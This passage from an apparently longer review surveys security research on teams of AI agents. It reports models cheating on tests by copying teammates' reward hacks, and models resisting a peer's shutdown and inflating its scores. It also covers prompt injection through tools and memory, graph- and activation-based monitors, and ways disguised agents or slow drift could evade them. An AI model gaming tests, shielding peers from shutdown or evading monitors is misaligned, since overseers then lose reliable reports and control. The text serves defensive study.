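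There was no lone-agent comparison, and one would make little sense here, because a leak needs somebody to receive it.

### Instructions passed down the team

An agent can also do harm by carrying out an instruction whose purpose it can't see. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, gave the same harmful requests to a single agent and to teams running on the same model. The user was the attacker, so no member of the team was hostile.

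A lone GPT-4o agent using a web browser completed 10% of the harmful tasks. A team with a planner and four specialists, each limited to one kind of action such as clicking or filling in forms, completed 31%. The planner refused in 45% of cases, compared with 75% for the lone agent, and the specialists almost never refused, because an order to click a button gives them little to object to.

Teamwork alone did not cause the increase, because when the planner directed a single agent with all the tools, the team completed only 3% to 5% of the harmful browser tasks, fewer than the lone agent. On programming tasks, though, every team design completed more of the harmful requests than the lone agent did, 14% to 26% compared with 9%. Although nobody planted an agent in this experiment, its comparison with a lone agent makes it better evidence of an effect of teamwork than most planted-agent experiments.

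Instructions can also enter through a tool, as they did when the web shop's researcher read the attacker's page. In Yan and colleagues' tests, attacks through tools succeeded 41% to 48% of the time without a defence, depending on how the team was structured. There is no comparison with a single agent, so some of these successes may be ordinary prompt injection that would have worked on one agent alone.

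### Cheating that spreads by example

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents that nobody had told to misbehave. Reward hacking means earning a pass by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, with designs and predictions fixed in advance, on six commercial models. The experiments included 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it worked. About 80% of these agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

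Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code just for particular test cases, and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not do the task. An agent cheated if it made the wrong test pass, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents that read the sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents whose instructions left it out.

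After each round, the agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with each piece labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The rise from 7% to 94% overstates the effect of a teammate's example, because the team agents had usually also read the sentence about acceptance. A later experiment varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record. Adding one accepted cheat to a record with none raised cheating from 44% to 96% in gpt-5.6-luna, from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra. The example therefore accounted for about half of the cheating in gpt-5.6-luna and nine-tenths in GPT-4.1.

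Vaid also tested whether agents copied a cheat more often when it came from a teammate. All 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when the record attributed it to a teammate, and 72 of 84 copied it when it appeared as their own earlier attempt. Loyalty to a teammate therefore explains very little of the copying. The team did harm mainly by putting a successful cheat where every member could read it.

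### Why rejecting the cheat did so little

Agents copied a cheat less often when the record marked it as rejected instead of accepted, but most still copied it. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. Vaid then had an AI reviewer read the code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw its decisions (34%) still cheated.

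When a cheat is accepted, other agents learn that cheating is allowed and how to do it. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission, but the record still shows code that passes the incorrect test, which every honest solution fails. Agents could run the visible tests and confirm that the rejected code passed. Even honest failures had some effect, as 14% of agents cheated after seeing six teammates submit correct code that failed, compared with none of those with an empty record.

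There is also good evidence that agents took acceptance as permission. They often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, although stated reasons can be unreliable. Changing the label but not the code is a better test, and it made a large difference. Vaid did not test deleting a rejected cheat from the record so that no agent could copy it.

Warnings from honest agents worked better, but only if they appeared in the team chat before the system accepted the cheat. When the cheat had no label, a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of cheats from 54 in 84 to 18. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after such a warning if the cheat was unlabelled, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it. A note from an honest agent in the shared record, where the code was, had almost no effect.

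### A cheat in a network of 256

Vaid next built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest. The record had no labels, so nothing marked the cheats as officially approved.

On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds. Only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated when the record was empty, so team size alone didn't cause the cheating.

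On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. A planted cheat can therefore spread widely on one task and not at all on another, and two problems are too few to show which outcome is more common. All the experiments also used programming tasks with a test that agents could not pass honestly, so the temptation to cheat was stronger than in most jobs.

Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Ranking companies on this basis would be unwise. Vaid notes that *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite order in other model versions, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

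Hu and colleagues deliberately brought out reward hacking in some agents. Even agents running on small open models passed the habit to agents running on stronger commercial ones. Cheating could also shift the assignment of tasks towards the agents that cheated. In the web shop, a planner that gave more work to whichever agent passed the most tests would end up giving more work to an agent that cheated on them.

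### What stays behind in shared memory

Removing a bad agent leaves behind what it wrote. *SoK* distinguishes messages, which affect whoever receives them, from stored information such as summaries, plans and histories, which can bring the attacker's influence back after the exchange has ended. In Yan and colleagues' tests, attacks that planted false material in memory succeeded in 29% to 35% of cases without a defence. These attacks succeeded less often than attacks through tools, but the tests again included no lone agent for comparison.

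In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem were more likely to cheat on the next, but mostly within the same conversation. The second problem came with an empty record, and 70% of these agents cheated on it, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance.

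Starting a fresh agent therefore got rid of most of the habit, at least when the notes didn't include the cheat itself or present it as accepted. It would help less against a false fact. If the researcher reports that the attacker's library is safe, a new coder will read the same report as the old one. The company would have to find the report, every summary based on it and any code that already uses the library.

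## Detectors built for teams of AI agents: how they work and how they were tested

Several research groups have built detectors that look for a compromised agent by examining the whole team instead of one agent at a time. Most treat the team as a graph, in which each agent is a node and each message channel is an edge. Others read the internal state of the agents' models or trace how a false claim moved from one agent to the next.

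### From a message to a removed agent

The detector in *G-Safeguard* checks the team at the end of each round of discussion. A small language model first turns everything an agent has written into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The messages sent along each edge also get a vector.

A graph neural network then updates each agent's vector by mixing in the vectors of the agents that wrote to it and of the messages they sent. After several updates, the vector depends on what the agent wrote, what it read, and what its correspondents had read. The network reduces the vector to one number, z, and converts that into a probability that the agent is under attack:

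p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a z of 2 gives about 88%. The software then cuts the outgoing edges of every agent it flags as risky. In the next round, a flagged agent can still read its teammates' messages, but they no longer receive anything from it.

If the detector flagged the web shop's researcher agent, the coder would get no more of its reports. But the coder would already have read the first one, because the detector runs after the agents have read each other's messages. The detector's developers acknowledge that it can limit the spread of an attack but can't prevent the first infections.

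To create labelled training examples, the researchers had teams of GPT-4o-mini agents work on test questions while some members argued for wrong answers, acted on harmful tool results or relied on false memories. They then trained the network to tell those members from their teammates.

In a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents answering common-sense questions, wrong answers spread from 29% to 46% of the agents without the detector, but stayed at 28% with it. Against tool attacks, the detector cut the share of misbehaving agents from 37% to 3%. A version trained on teams of eight also worked on larger teams, cutting the share from 51% to 12% in a team of 65.

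The results were worse with some other models. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Haiku gave in to tool attacks more often with the detector than without it in all four team shapes (in a chain, 29% with it and 21% without). For DeepSeek-V3 agents in a chain, the rate was 43% either way. Every training conversation came from GPT-4o-mini agents, so the network may partly have learned how a deceived GPT-4o-mini agent writes.

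### Learning from normal conversations

A company rarely has labelled examples of attacks on its own agents, so *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector on normal conversations alone. For each agent, the detector combines the agent's own vector with the average vector of the agents that write to it and the average vector of the whole team. Training adds random noise to some vectors, and the detector learns to place the normal agents close together and the noisy ones far from them.

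An agent's score is then its average similarity to the team, with the sign reversed:

score(i) = −(1/N) × Σ sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)

N is the number of agents, zᵢ is agent i's processed vector, and the sum runs over all agents j. The agent least like its teammates gets the highest score.

This is anomaly detection that compares each agent with its teammates, so it works only if most agents are sound and sound agents write similar things. Both conditions hold when the agents all answer the same question, as they did in most of these tests. In the web shop, the researcher, coder and reviewer write very different things even when nothing is wrong, so a difference between agents is weaker evidence of a compromise there.

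Learning without labels helps against unfamiliar attacks. Miao and colleagues trained G-Safeguard and BlindGuard without examples of planted false memories, then tested them on that attack. BlindGuard, which learns without labels, had an AUC (the chance that it ranks a bad agent above a sound one) of 73–79%. G-Safeguard's was 60–64%, compared with 94–96% when its training had included such attacks.

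An attacker can also bury one harmful phrase in an otherwise ordinary message, where a single vector for the whole message may not register it. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, added word-level cues. Their detector, XG-Guard, averages the agents' vectors to get the theme of the conversation, then measures how far each message and each word lies from it:

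score = message score + c × word score

Here c is the covariance of the two scores, which is positive when they tend to rank the agents in the same order and negative when they tend to rank them in opposite orders. For tool attacks on a tree-shaped team, the AUC was 99.6% with this weighting, 91% with the message score alone, and 48% with a simple average of the two scores.

XG-Guard also highlights the words that raised an agent's score, such as "should be accepted as accurate", though it sometimes highlights punctuation. An analyst could use the highlighted words to dismiss a false alarm quickly. Pan and colleagues write that the AUC exceeded 90% in every setting, but their results include figures of 87% and 89.8%.

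### Three bad agents in every test

In the main tests of BlindGuard and XG-Guard, exactly three agents are compromised, and the detector flags the three with the highest scores. A company wouldn't know how many of its agents were compromised, or whether any were.

This design also ties the two kinds of error together, because each bad agent that the detector misses leaves a place for a sound one. In a team of eight, missing a quarter of the bad agents means wrongly flagging 15% of the sound ones. The papers report AUC instead of these rates, but nearly all the figures are multiples of 1/225. That is what 60 teams of eight would produce if the researchers scored only the flags and ignored the rest of the ranking. If so, the hit rate follows from the AUC:

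hit rate = 1 − (1 − AUC) / 0.8

G-Safeguard has an average hit rate of about 98% and an average false positive rate of 1% across Pan and colleagues' 24 combinations of attack and team shape. The averages are 94% and 3% for XG-Guard, and 73% and 16% for BlindGuard.

The attack success rates differ much less. For prompt attacks on a chain of agents answering common-sense questions, the share giving wrong answers was 43% with no defence, 20% with G-Safeguard, 22% with XG-Guard and 24% with BlindGuard. TAM, a general method for finding anomalies in graphs, ranked the agents only slightly better than chance but still cut the share to 28%. Isolating any three agents out of eight removes some bad messages, so a lower attack success rate is poor evidence that a detector found the right agents.

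### Reading the model's internal state

A detector that reads messages can catch only what shows in them. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, read activations instead, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. Their detector, AcMAS, takes the activations from the model's last layer as the agent finishes its reply and scales them to a vector of length 1. It compares this vector, h, with a prototype, μ, which is the average of such vectors from normal runs:

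d = 1 − (h · μ)

The product h · μ falls as the directions of h and μ diverge, so d grows as the agent departs from normal. AcMAS flags an agent when d exceeds 0.12.

It doesn't cut a flagged agent off. It moves the agent's activations part of the way back towards the prototype and has the model write the reply again. The fraction of the way is

λ = (d − 0.12) / (0.35 − 0.12)

with a maximum of 1. An agent with a d of 0.20 would move about 35% of the way.

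Xu and colleagues tested AcMAS on common-sense and maths questions, tool use, and tasks that relied on memory. Between 0% and 40% of the agents were compromised. The prompt attacks copied the format and style of ordinary questions, which made them hard to detect from their wording. Some teams worked in rounds, while in others each agent started as soon as its own task was ready.

The table gives hit rates followed by false positive rates. The first column uses the estimates derived from Pan and colleagues' AUC figures, and the other columns give the range across Xu and colleagues' five sets of tasks.

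| Detector | Pan and colleagues, in rounds | Xu and colleagues, in rounds | Xu and colleagues, no rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | 98% / 1% | 78–82% / 20–26% | 49–55% / 45–50% |
| BlindGuard | 73% / 16% | 59–63% / 30–35% | 37–42% / 52–56% |
| XG-Guard | 94% / 3% | not tested | not tested |
| AcMAS | not tested | 93–95% / 4–6% | 92–94% / 5–7% |

When agents did not communicate in rounds, G-Safeguard performed close to chance, and BlindGuard flagged a larger share of the sound agents than of the bad ones. Xu and colleagues attribute this to delays and irregular timing, which produce message patterns absent from the orderly rounds used to train a graph network. This matters for the web shop because its agents hand work to one another without rounds of discussion.

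The fall in G-Safeguard's hit rate from 98% to about 80% is harder to interpret. The attacks were better disguised, but the agents also ran on a different model, and researchers have less reason to tune a rival's detector than their own. The graph detectors' results also had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points between runs.

AcMAS's reported figures are not quite consistent. On the common-sense questions, it had a hit rate of 95%, a false positive rate of 4% and a precision of 96%, which is possible only if roughly half the agents were compromised. But the paper gives a maximum of 40% for these tests. The discrepancy doesn't affect the hit rate or the false positive rate, but it makes the precision unreliable even for the test set.

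The method also needs access to a model's activations, which a company has only if it runs an open model itself. Each model needs its own prototype. When agents move to a new kind of work, accuracy drops until the company has collected new normal examples, though 50 to 100 are enough.

### Tracing how the influence moved

An attack can enter a team through one agent and show up in the behavior of another. In the web shop, the coder installs the attacker's library, but the attack came in through a web page that the researcher read. PropGuard, the detector that Yan and colleagues built, tries to trace the odd behavior back to where the attack started.

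The detector builds a graph with a separate node for each agent in each round. Edges link each node to the same agent's node in the next round and to the nodes of agents that used its messages. A fast scoring network reads only the replies and picks the most suspicious nodes. A small language model then explores outwards from each of these. At every step, it reads what the neighbouring agents had received, remembered and got from their tools, and either adds one of them to the suspicious area or stops.

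Yan and colleagues trained this explorer by reinforcement learning. It received a higher reward for covering the nodes that the attack had reached and a small penalty for each extra node, which discouraged flagging the whole team. The training needs a record of the attack's path, which the researchers had because they had staged the attacks.

A larger model then classifies each node in the suspicious area as harmful or harmless and identifies whether any harm came from a message, a tool, the agent's memory or the agent itself. PropGuard treats harmful nodes with no harmful node before them as the sources. It repairs these, for instance by cleaning the memory or running the tool again, and replays every later step that depended on them.

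In the web shop, this would mean correcting the researcher's report and having the coder and reviewer repeat their work. Replaying works well for text, but it couldn't recall a payment or undo the theft of customers' card numbers.

In a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents, PropGuard cut the attack success rate from 52% to 16% on common-sense questions, from 44% to 6% for tool attacks and from 29% to 7% for memory attacks. The team as a whole withstood the attack on 75% of common-sense tasks, up from 47% and the same as with G-Safeguard. For tool attacks, the share rose from 58% to 95%, compared with 80% for G-Safeguard.

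Much of the benefit came from using the agents' received messages, memories and tool results as well as their replies. When Yan and colleagues removed this additional information, the success rate of tool attacks on a randomly connected team rose from 7% to 23%.

### What a monitor can see

*SoK* mentions other monitors, including SentinelAgent, PeerGuard and SentinelNet, that use the pattern of communication, the messages themselves or an agent's history with its peers. A monitor placed beside one agent can observe its neighbours in detail but may miss an attack that runs through several agents. A central monitor can follow the whole run, often through less detailed logs, but the company has to trust one component with everybody's data.

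Monitors are also limited by timing, because most of the detectors above act after a message has arrived. SAIGuard, another system in the review, predicts how a message would change the receiving agent and can stop the message before delivery. In the web shop example, this could mean blocking the researcher's report instead of finding the library after the coder has installed it.

Some agents share a model's internal numerical state directly for part of their work instead of exchanging text. A monitor that reads only messages can't audit that channel. The review lists LCGuard, a defence designed for it, but notes that covert channels remain hard to control. Two compromised agents can also coordinate through ordinary-looking messages, and a monitor may find nothing wrong with any single message.

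### Agents that hide their intent

Many of the attackers in these tests made little effort to hide. A competent insider would behave as normally as possible, and *Who's the Mole?* (2025) studies this kind of insider. The researchers designed four kinds of agent that keep up their assigned role while making the team's work worse, and tested them with three communication structures.

Their detector, AgentXposed, profiles each agent using HEXACO, a model of human personality. It then asks suspicious agents increasingly pointed questions, following the Reid technique for interrogating suspects. The researchers report high accuracy on every kind of bad agent they tested.

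AgentXposed did much worse in Yan and colleagues' tests, which used different attacks. They tested the version that removes the suspect from the team. On maths problems, the attack success rate rose in all four team shapes, for example from 25% to 38% in a chain and from 23% to 43% in a tree. The removals may not be the cause, because the Challenger and the Inspector, which don't remove agents, also raised the attack success rate on these problems. Something about the maths tests may have disrupted all three methods.

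Miao and colleagues tested BlindGuard against disguised bad agents by giving each one the correct answer and telling it to imitate the reasoning behind that answer while arguing for a wrong one. The disguise made little difference. The AUC was 76–84%, compared with 75–86% for the undisguised attack. Even without the disguise, though, BlindGuard missed between a fifth and a third of the bad agents.

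They also tried a decoy, in which one of the three bad agents wrote something completely irrelevant to get itself flagged while the other two stayed subtle. The trick failed. In a chain, the attack success rate after three rounds was 19% with BlindGuard and 20% with G-Safeguard, compared with 32% with no defence. But the detector could flag three agents, enough to cover the decoy and both accomplices. If it had flagged only one, the decoy could have shielded the other two.

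Disguising the text is less effective against AcMAS, which uses agents' activations instead. In teams that work in rounds, AcMAS updates its prototype after each round, keeping 70% of the old one and taking 30% from the agents it has just classified as normal. An attacker who changes an agent's activations slowly might therefore shift what counts as normal, much as an employee could with a profile based on the last 30 days of work.

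When Xu and colleagues turned the updates off, the hit rate fell from 95% to 89% and precision fell from 96% to 85%. They suggest admitting only agents that look clearly harmless, and they leave attackers who adapt to AcMAS for future work.

### What it costs to remove an agent

Graph detectors usually respond to a suspect by isolating it. How much this harms the team's work depends on whether another agent can do the suspect's job. If eight agents answer the same question, the team can manage without one. In Xu and colleagues' hardest task, five specialists each did one step of answering a complicated question, such as finding documents or choosing evidence. Isolating the agents that G-Safeguard flagged reduced the share of tasks the team completed from 96% to 68%, and isolating those that BlindGuard flagged reduced it to 66%. With AcMAS, which corrects agents and keeps them in the team,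 the team completed 96% of tasks.

A task counts as completed here if the team produced a final answer, right or wrong. A separate comparison is cleaner because it used the same detector and changed only the response to flagged agents. When AcMAS isolated these agents instead of correcting them, completion fell from 98% to 68%, and the attack success rate rose from 5% to 15%.

In a similar comparison, Yan and colleagues found that replacing PropGuard's repairs with simple removal lowered the team's success by 7 to 10 percentage points, depending on the attack, and slightly raised the attack success rate. *INFA-Guard* (2026) describes another detector that follows the spread of an attack. Its repair step mattered more than any other component. Without it, attack success rose to 12.9% and team success fell to 86.5%.

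None of these comparisons isolates the harm of removing a sound agent, because the removals include both rightly and wrongly flagged agents. Suppose a team needs all five of its specialists to finish a job, and a detector wrongly flags 2% of sound agents, each independently. The detector would then remove at least one needed agent from almost 10% of the jobs that nobody had attacked.

Mistakes do less harm when the response is gentler. A company could hold back a flagged agent's message until someone has checked it, or have the agent repeat its work. Correcting a reply with AcMAS takes about 12% as long as writing one, so a false alarm adds little delay, but pulling a sound agent towards the average could still make its answer worse.

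### The same detector when attacks are rare

The detectors' scores look much less impressive at a realistic base rate. A detector that catches 95% of bad agents and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones would be slightly better than XG-Guard's average. In 100 teams of eight agents with three bad agents each, it would flag 285 of the 300 bad agents and 10 of the 500 sound ones, so about 97% of the agents it flagged would be bad.

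Suppose a company uses a detector with the same two rates to judge whole runs, and an attacker has compromised 1 run in 10,000. In a million runs, the detector catches 95 of the 100 compromised runs and wrongly flags 19,998 others. Its precision is about 0.5%, or roughly 210 false alarms for every true one.

| | Test teams | Company's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 37.5% of agents | 0.01% of runs |
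| True alarms | 285 | 95 |
| False alarms | 10 | 19,998 |
| Precision | 97% | 0.5% |

Axelsson's argument about computer networks applies here unchanged. For half the alarms to be true at this base rate, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,500 sound runs.

The rate of 1 attacked run in 10,000 is an assumption, and a team that reads hostile web pages all day might face attacks far more often. If 1 run in 100 were attacked, precision would be about 32%, which would be usable if each alarm took only a minute to check.

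The published tests are too small to show whether any detector meets the stricter requirement. Sixty teams with five sound agents each contain 300 sound agents. Even if a detector flagged none of them, its actual false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 1%. To show with reasonable confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,500, researchers would need more than 30,000 sound cases with no false alarms. These data should be fairly easy to collect, since running sound teams requires no attacker.

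Repeated checks add to the problem. If a detector examines each of eight agents after each of three rounds, it makes 24 judgements per run. With a false positive rate of 2% for each judgement and independent errors, it would flag at least one agent in 38% of runs that have no compromised or malicious agent. As with employees, the errors would probably cluster on the same agents, which would lower that percentage.

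A detector that always flags three agents is even worse, since it would isolate three good agents in every team that has no bad ones. Miao and colleagues therefore also tested a version of BlindGuard that flags agents using a fixed threshold. It did about as well as the original against prompt attacks on a chain or tree, but let more memory attacks succeed in a star-shaped team (16%, compared with 9%). These teams again contained three bad agents, so the test doesn't show how many agents the threshold would flag in a team with none. Xu and colleagues did include teams with no bad agents, but averaged the results for those teams with the rest.

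Speed isn't much of an obstacle to checking every run, though most of the work would be in dealing with the alarms. BlindGuard added about 0.03 minutes to a three-round discussion that took 0.53 minutes, and detection with AcMAS took about 0.2% as long as writing a reply.

### An audit of the evaluations

The problems with these tests are common in the wider field. *SoK* examines 44 works whose main contribution is a security evaluation of agent teams. Of these, 42 fix the team's membership before the run begins. The other two let agents start new agents, but only to a limited extent and under a single administrator.

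A company's team may change during a job if the lead starts new helpers or an outside firm's agent joins halfway through. A detector would then have to judge an agent with no history in the team, which might look abnormal just because it was new. An attacker able to create agents could also raise the proportion of bad ones, which could undermine any method that assumes most agents are sound.

The review found that 13 of the 44 works calculate an attack success rate (ASR), but some count agents while others count messages or whole runs, and they define success differently. The detector papers have the same problem. For prompt attacks on undefended teams answering common-sense questions from the same collection, *G-Safeguard* reports a rate of 46% (for a chain) and Xu and colleagues report 91%. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the first is the share of agents that gave wrong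 answers, including honest mistakes, and the second is the chance that an attack achieved its aim. The review recommends stating the unit in the name, as in "per-run ASR", and specifying exactly what counts as a success.

Detailed records don't necessarily explain a failure either. Twenty of the 44 works recorded full runs, but according to the review, only one of them, Agent-BOM, explicitly mapped which events depended on which. Without such a map, a log can show that the researcher read a hostile page and that the coder later installed a bad library, but not whether the first caused the second. The review recommends testing the suspected path by replaying the run with one step changed.

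Researchers have tested recovery less directly than prevention or containment. A full test would have to check every copy of the attacker's material and any permissions the compromised agent had passed on. PropGuard's replays are a step in this direction, but its main measures count agents that still misbehave and tasks that still fail. In the web shop, both measures could look normal while the attacker's library was still in the code.

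## Separating duties among AI agents: when a second agent is an independent check

Unlike a detector, separation of duties can stop a bad agent that nobody has recognised. In the web shop, the coder could write a change and the reviewer could approve it. A third component would hold the password to the live site and install only changes the reviewer has approved.

### Who proposes, who approves and who holds the password

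In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested a similar arrangement around a single agent. A planner drafts each action, a policy gate allows or refuses it, an executor carries out only the allowed actions, and an auditor later reads the log. The gate is an ordinary program with 17 rules, so text that fools a language model does not work on it.

Jing also tried a simpler method, instructing models to get approval before doing anything dangerous. Three models still allowed 78% of the dangerous operations, and one of them treated the request "please execute this" as approval.

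In Jing's benchmark, 98.3% of attacks succeeded without any safeguards, 30.8% with the system but not its sandbox, and 7.7% with the full system. A good part of the protection therefore came from the sandbox, which contained actions that the gate had wrongly approved.

An approval also has to refer to the exact file that will run. In Jing's first version, an agent could get a harmless file approved and then replace it with a different file. A later version let an agent reuse an old approval. Jing closed both gaps by tying each approval to a code computed from the file's contents and making each approval valid only once. *L3M* (2026) describes a software build based on the same principle, in which the agent that builds a program cannot run it and the agent that runs it cannot change it.

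In the web shop, these rules would ensure that the approved change is the one that goes live. They wouldn't keep out the attacker's library, because the reviewer approved it in good faith. Keeping it out depends on whether a second agent would notice what the first one missed.

### Reviewers that miss the same things

Suppose the company adds a second reviewer, and each reviewer misses 10% of bad changes. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. More generally, if p is the share that each misses and r is the correlation between their misses:

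share missed by both = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If two reviewers each miss 10% of bad changes, the share that both miss depends on r, the correlation between their misses. At r = 0 their misses are unrelated, and at r = 1 they miss exactly the same changes. At r = 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.5%, of bad changes. Out of 1,000 bad changes, the first reviewer misses 100. An independent second reviewer would catch 90 of those, but at r = 0.5 the second reviewer catches only 45.

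*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

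These percentages cover only questions that the models had already got wrong, so they aren't values of r. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation directly. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence supported, contradicted or had no bearing on another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. With that correlation, if two reviewers each miss 10% of bad changes, 4.5% of bad changes would get past both.

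Kohli also calculated how many independent votes a panel of k judges is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine judges with r = 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong. People disagree about many of these sentences, so the correlation might be different for code. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for judges of chatbot answers, with ten models equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family or the prompt style did not remove the shared errors.

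A majority vote can also reject a correct answer that only a minority of members gave. On the Colombian law questions, at least one of 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, but the majority was right only 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). A company could instead let any reviewer block a change. A problem flagged by only one reviewer would then still stop the change, but the company would also have to deal with every reviewer's false alarms.

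In the experiment closest to the web shop, from *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation that one model had written. Two reviews by that same model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. One such review combined with one by a different model found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the outside models, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also could not verify the records of the same-model reviews.

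All these experiments measured ordinary mistakes. An attacker would prefer to send something that most models overlook, so the correlation could well be higher for attacks.

### Favouring one's own work, or a peer

A reviewer may also see a fault and excuse it. According to *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models judge the same action more leniently when it appears to be their own, especially when the code is incorrect or the action is harmful. This is a reason not to let a coding agent approve its own change in the same session.

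How much models favour their own work is less certain. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) examined 37,448 comparisons and found that only 10.4% of the apparent bias exceeded a control baseline. A weak judge may vote for its own wrong answer simply because it can't tell the answer is wrong. A company with that problem needs a more capable reviewer, since another weak model from a different supplier would not help much.

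Models can also protect one another. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, all eight models tested acted to save another model from shutdown without being asked. The rates reached 99% in some conditions and were higher when the other model had been cooperative. Some models that had to evaluate a peer inflated its score to keep it above the shutdown threshold, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026).

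Rejecting a line of code is much less serious than shutting down a model, so these rates don't show how often a reviewer would pass a colleague's bad change. The company could still reduce the temptation by not telling the reviewer who wrote the change or what would follow a rejection. This resembles paying human approvers the same whether or not a deal goes through.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) recommends checking code against an external specification, because a reviewing model tends to share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code. In the web shop, the specification could include a list of permitted libraries. A simple program could compare the coder's change with the list, and it would not share the coder's blind spots.

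### Three bad agents in seven

If a group of agents has to agree on a decision, it needs at least 3f + 1 members to withstand f members that may lie or misbehave in any way, a classical result that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) attributes to Lamport and colleagues in 1982. Agreement is therefore guaranteed only if fewer than a third of the members are faulty.

Counting replies shows why. The f faulty members of a group of n might never answer, so the group must be able to decide after n − f replies. Any two sets of n − f members share at least n − 2f members. If all the shared members were faulty, they could back one decision in one set and a different decision in the other. To rule this out, n − 2f must be greater than f, so n must be greater than 3f.

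In a group of seven agents with two bad ones, any two sets of five share at least three agents, so at least one shared agent is sound. If three are bad, two sets of four may share only one agent, and that agent may be lying. *SoK* uses three bad agents in seven as its example of a group the guarantee doesn't cover. A group needs ten agents to withstand three bad ones.

The guarantee covers only agreement, so the agents can still agree on something false. If seven agents all read the poisoned web page and believed it, they would agree to install the attacker's library, and the voting procedure would have worked as designed. The guarantee also holds only while the number of faulty agents stays below a known limit. When agents share a model or a source, one page can compromise all seven at once.

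Honest mistakes also count toward the number of faulty agents a group can tolerate. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) counts mistaken agents as faulty along with hostile ones, because sound agents can't tell them apart. If two agents in a group of seven are mistaken, the group can't tolerate an attacker as well. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* adds that the classical methods assume members whose behaviour others can predict and verify, whereas a language model may answer the same question differently each time.

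*The Six Sigma Agent* avoids the strict bound by assuming that agents make mistakes but never attack. A majority vote among seven agents could then still be right if three were wrong. But when agents share errors, a wrong majority is much more likely than it would be if their errors were independent. In Kohli's test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

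The fraction of bad agents is hard to define when agents can start other agents. Two bad agents in seven are within the limit, but if one of them starts a helper that follows its instructions, three in eight are bad, which exceeds the limit. A company could prevent this by giving votes only to agents it admitted itself.

In practice, agents can fail to agree even when the number of hostile agents is well within the bound. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) tested whether groups of small Qwen3 models could settle on a number when none of them preferred a particular one. Larger groups did worse even when no agent was hostile, and a single hostile agent made agreement collapse. The 1982 result still holds, because the models decided for themselves what to propose instead of following a classical procedure.

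### How a request gains authority on the way

Even when a company divides permissions correctly, agents can still combine them. The researcher in the web shop cannot install anything, but the coder can, and the coder acts on what the researcher tells it. This makes the coder a confused deputy, a program that can be led to misuse its permissions for someone who lacks them. In the original example, which *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells, the deputy was a compiler with permission to write in a protected directory that also held a billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote it.

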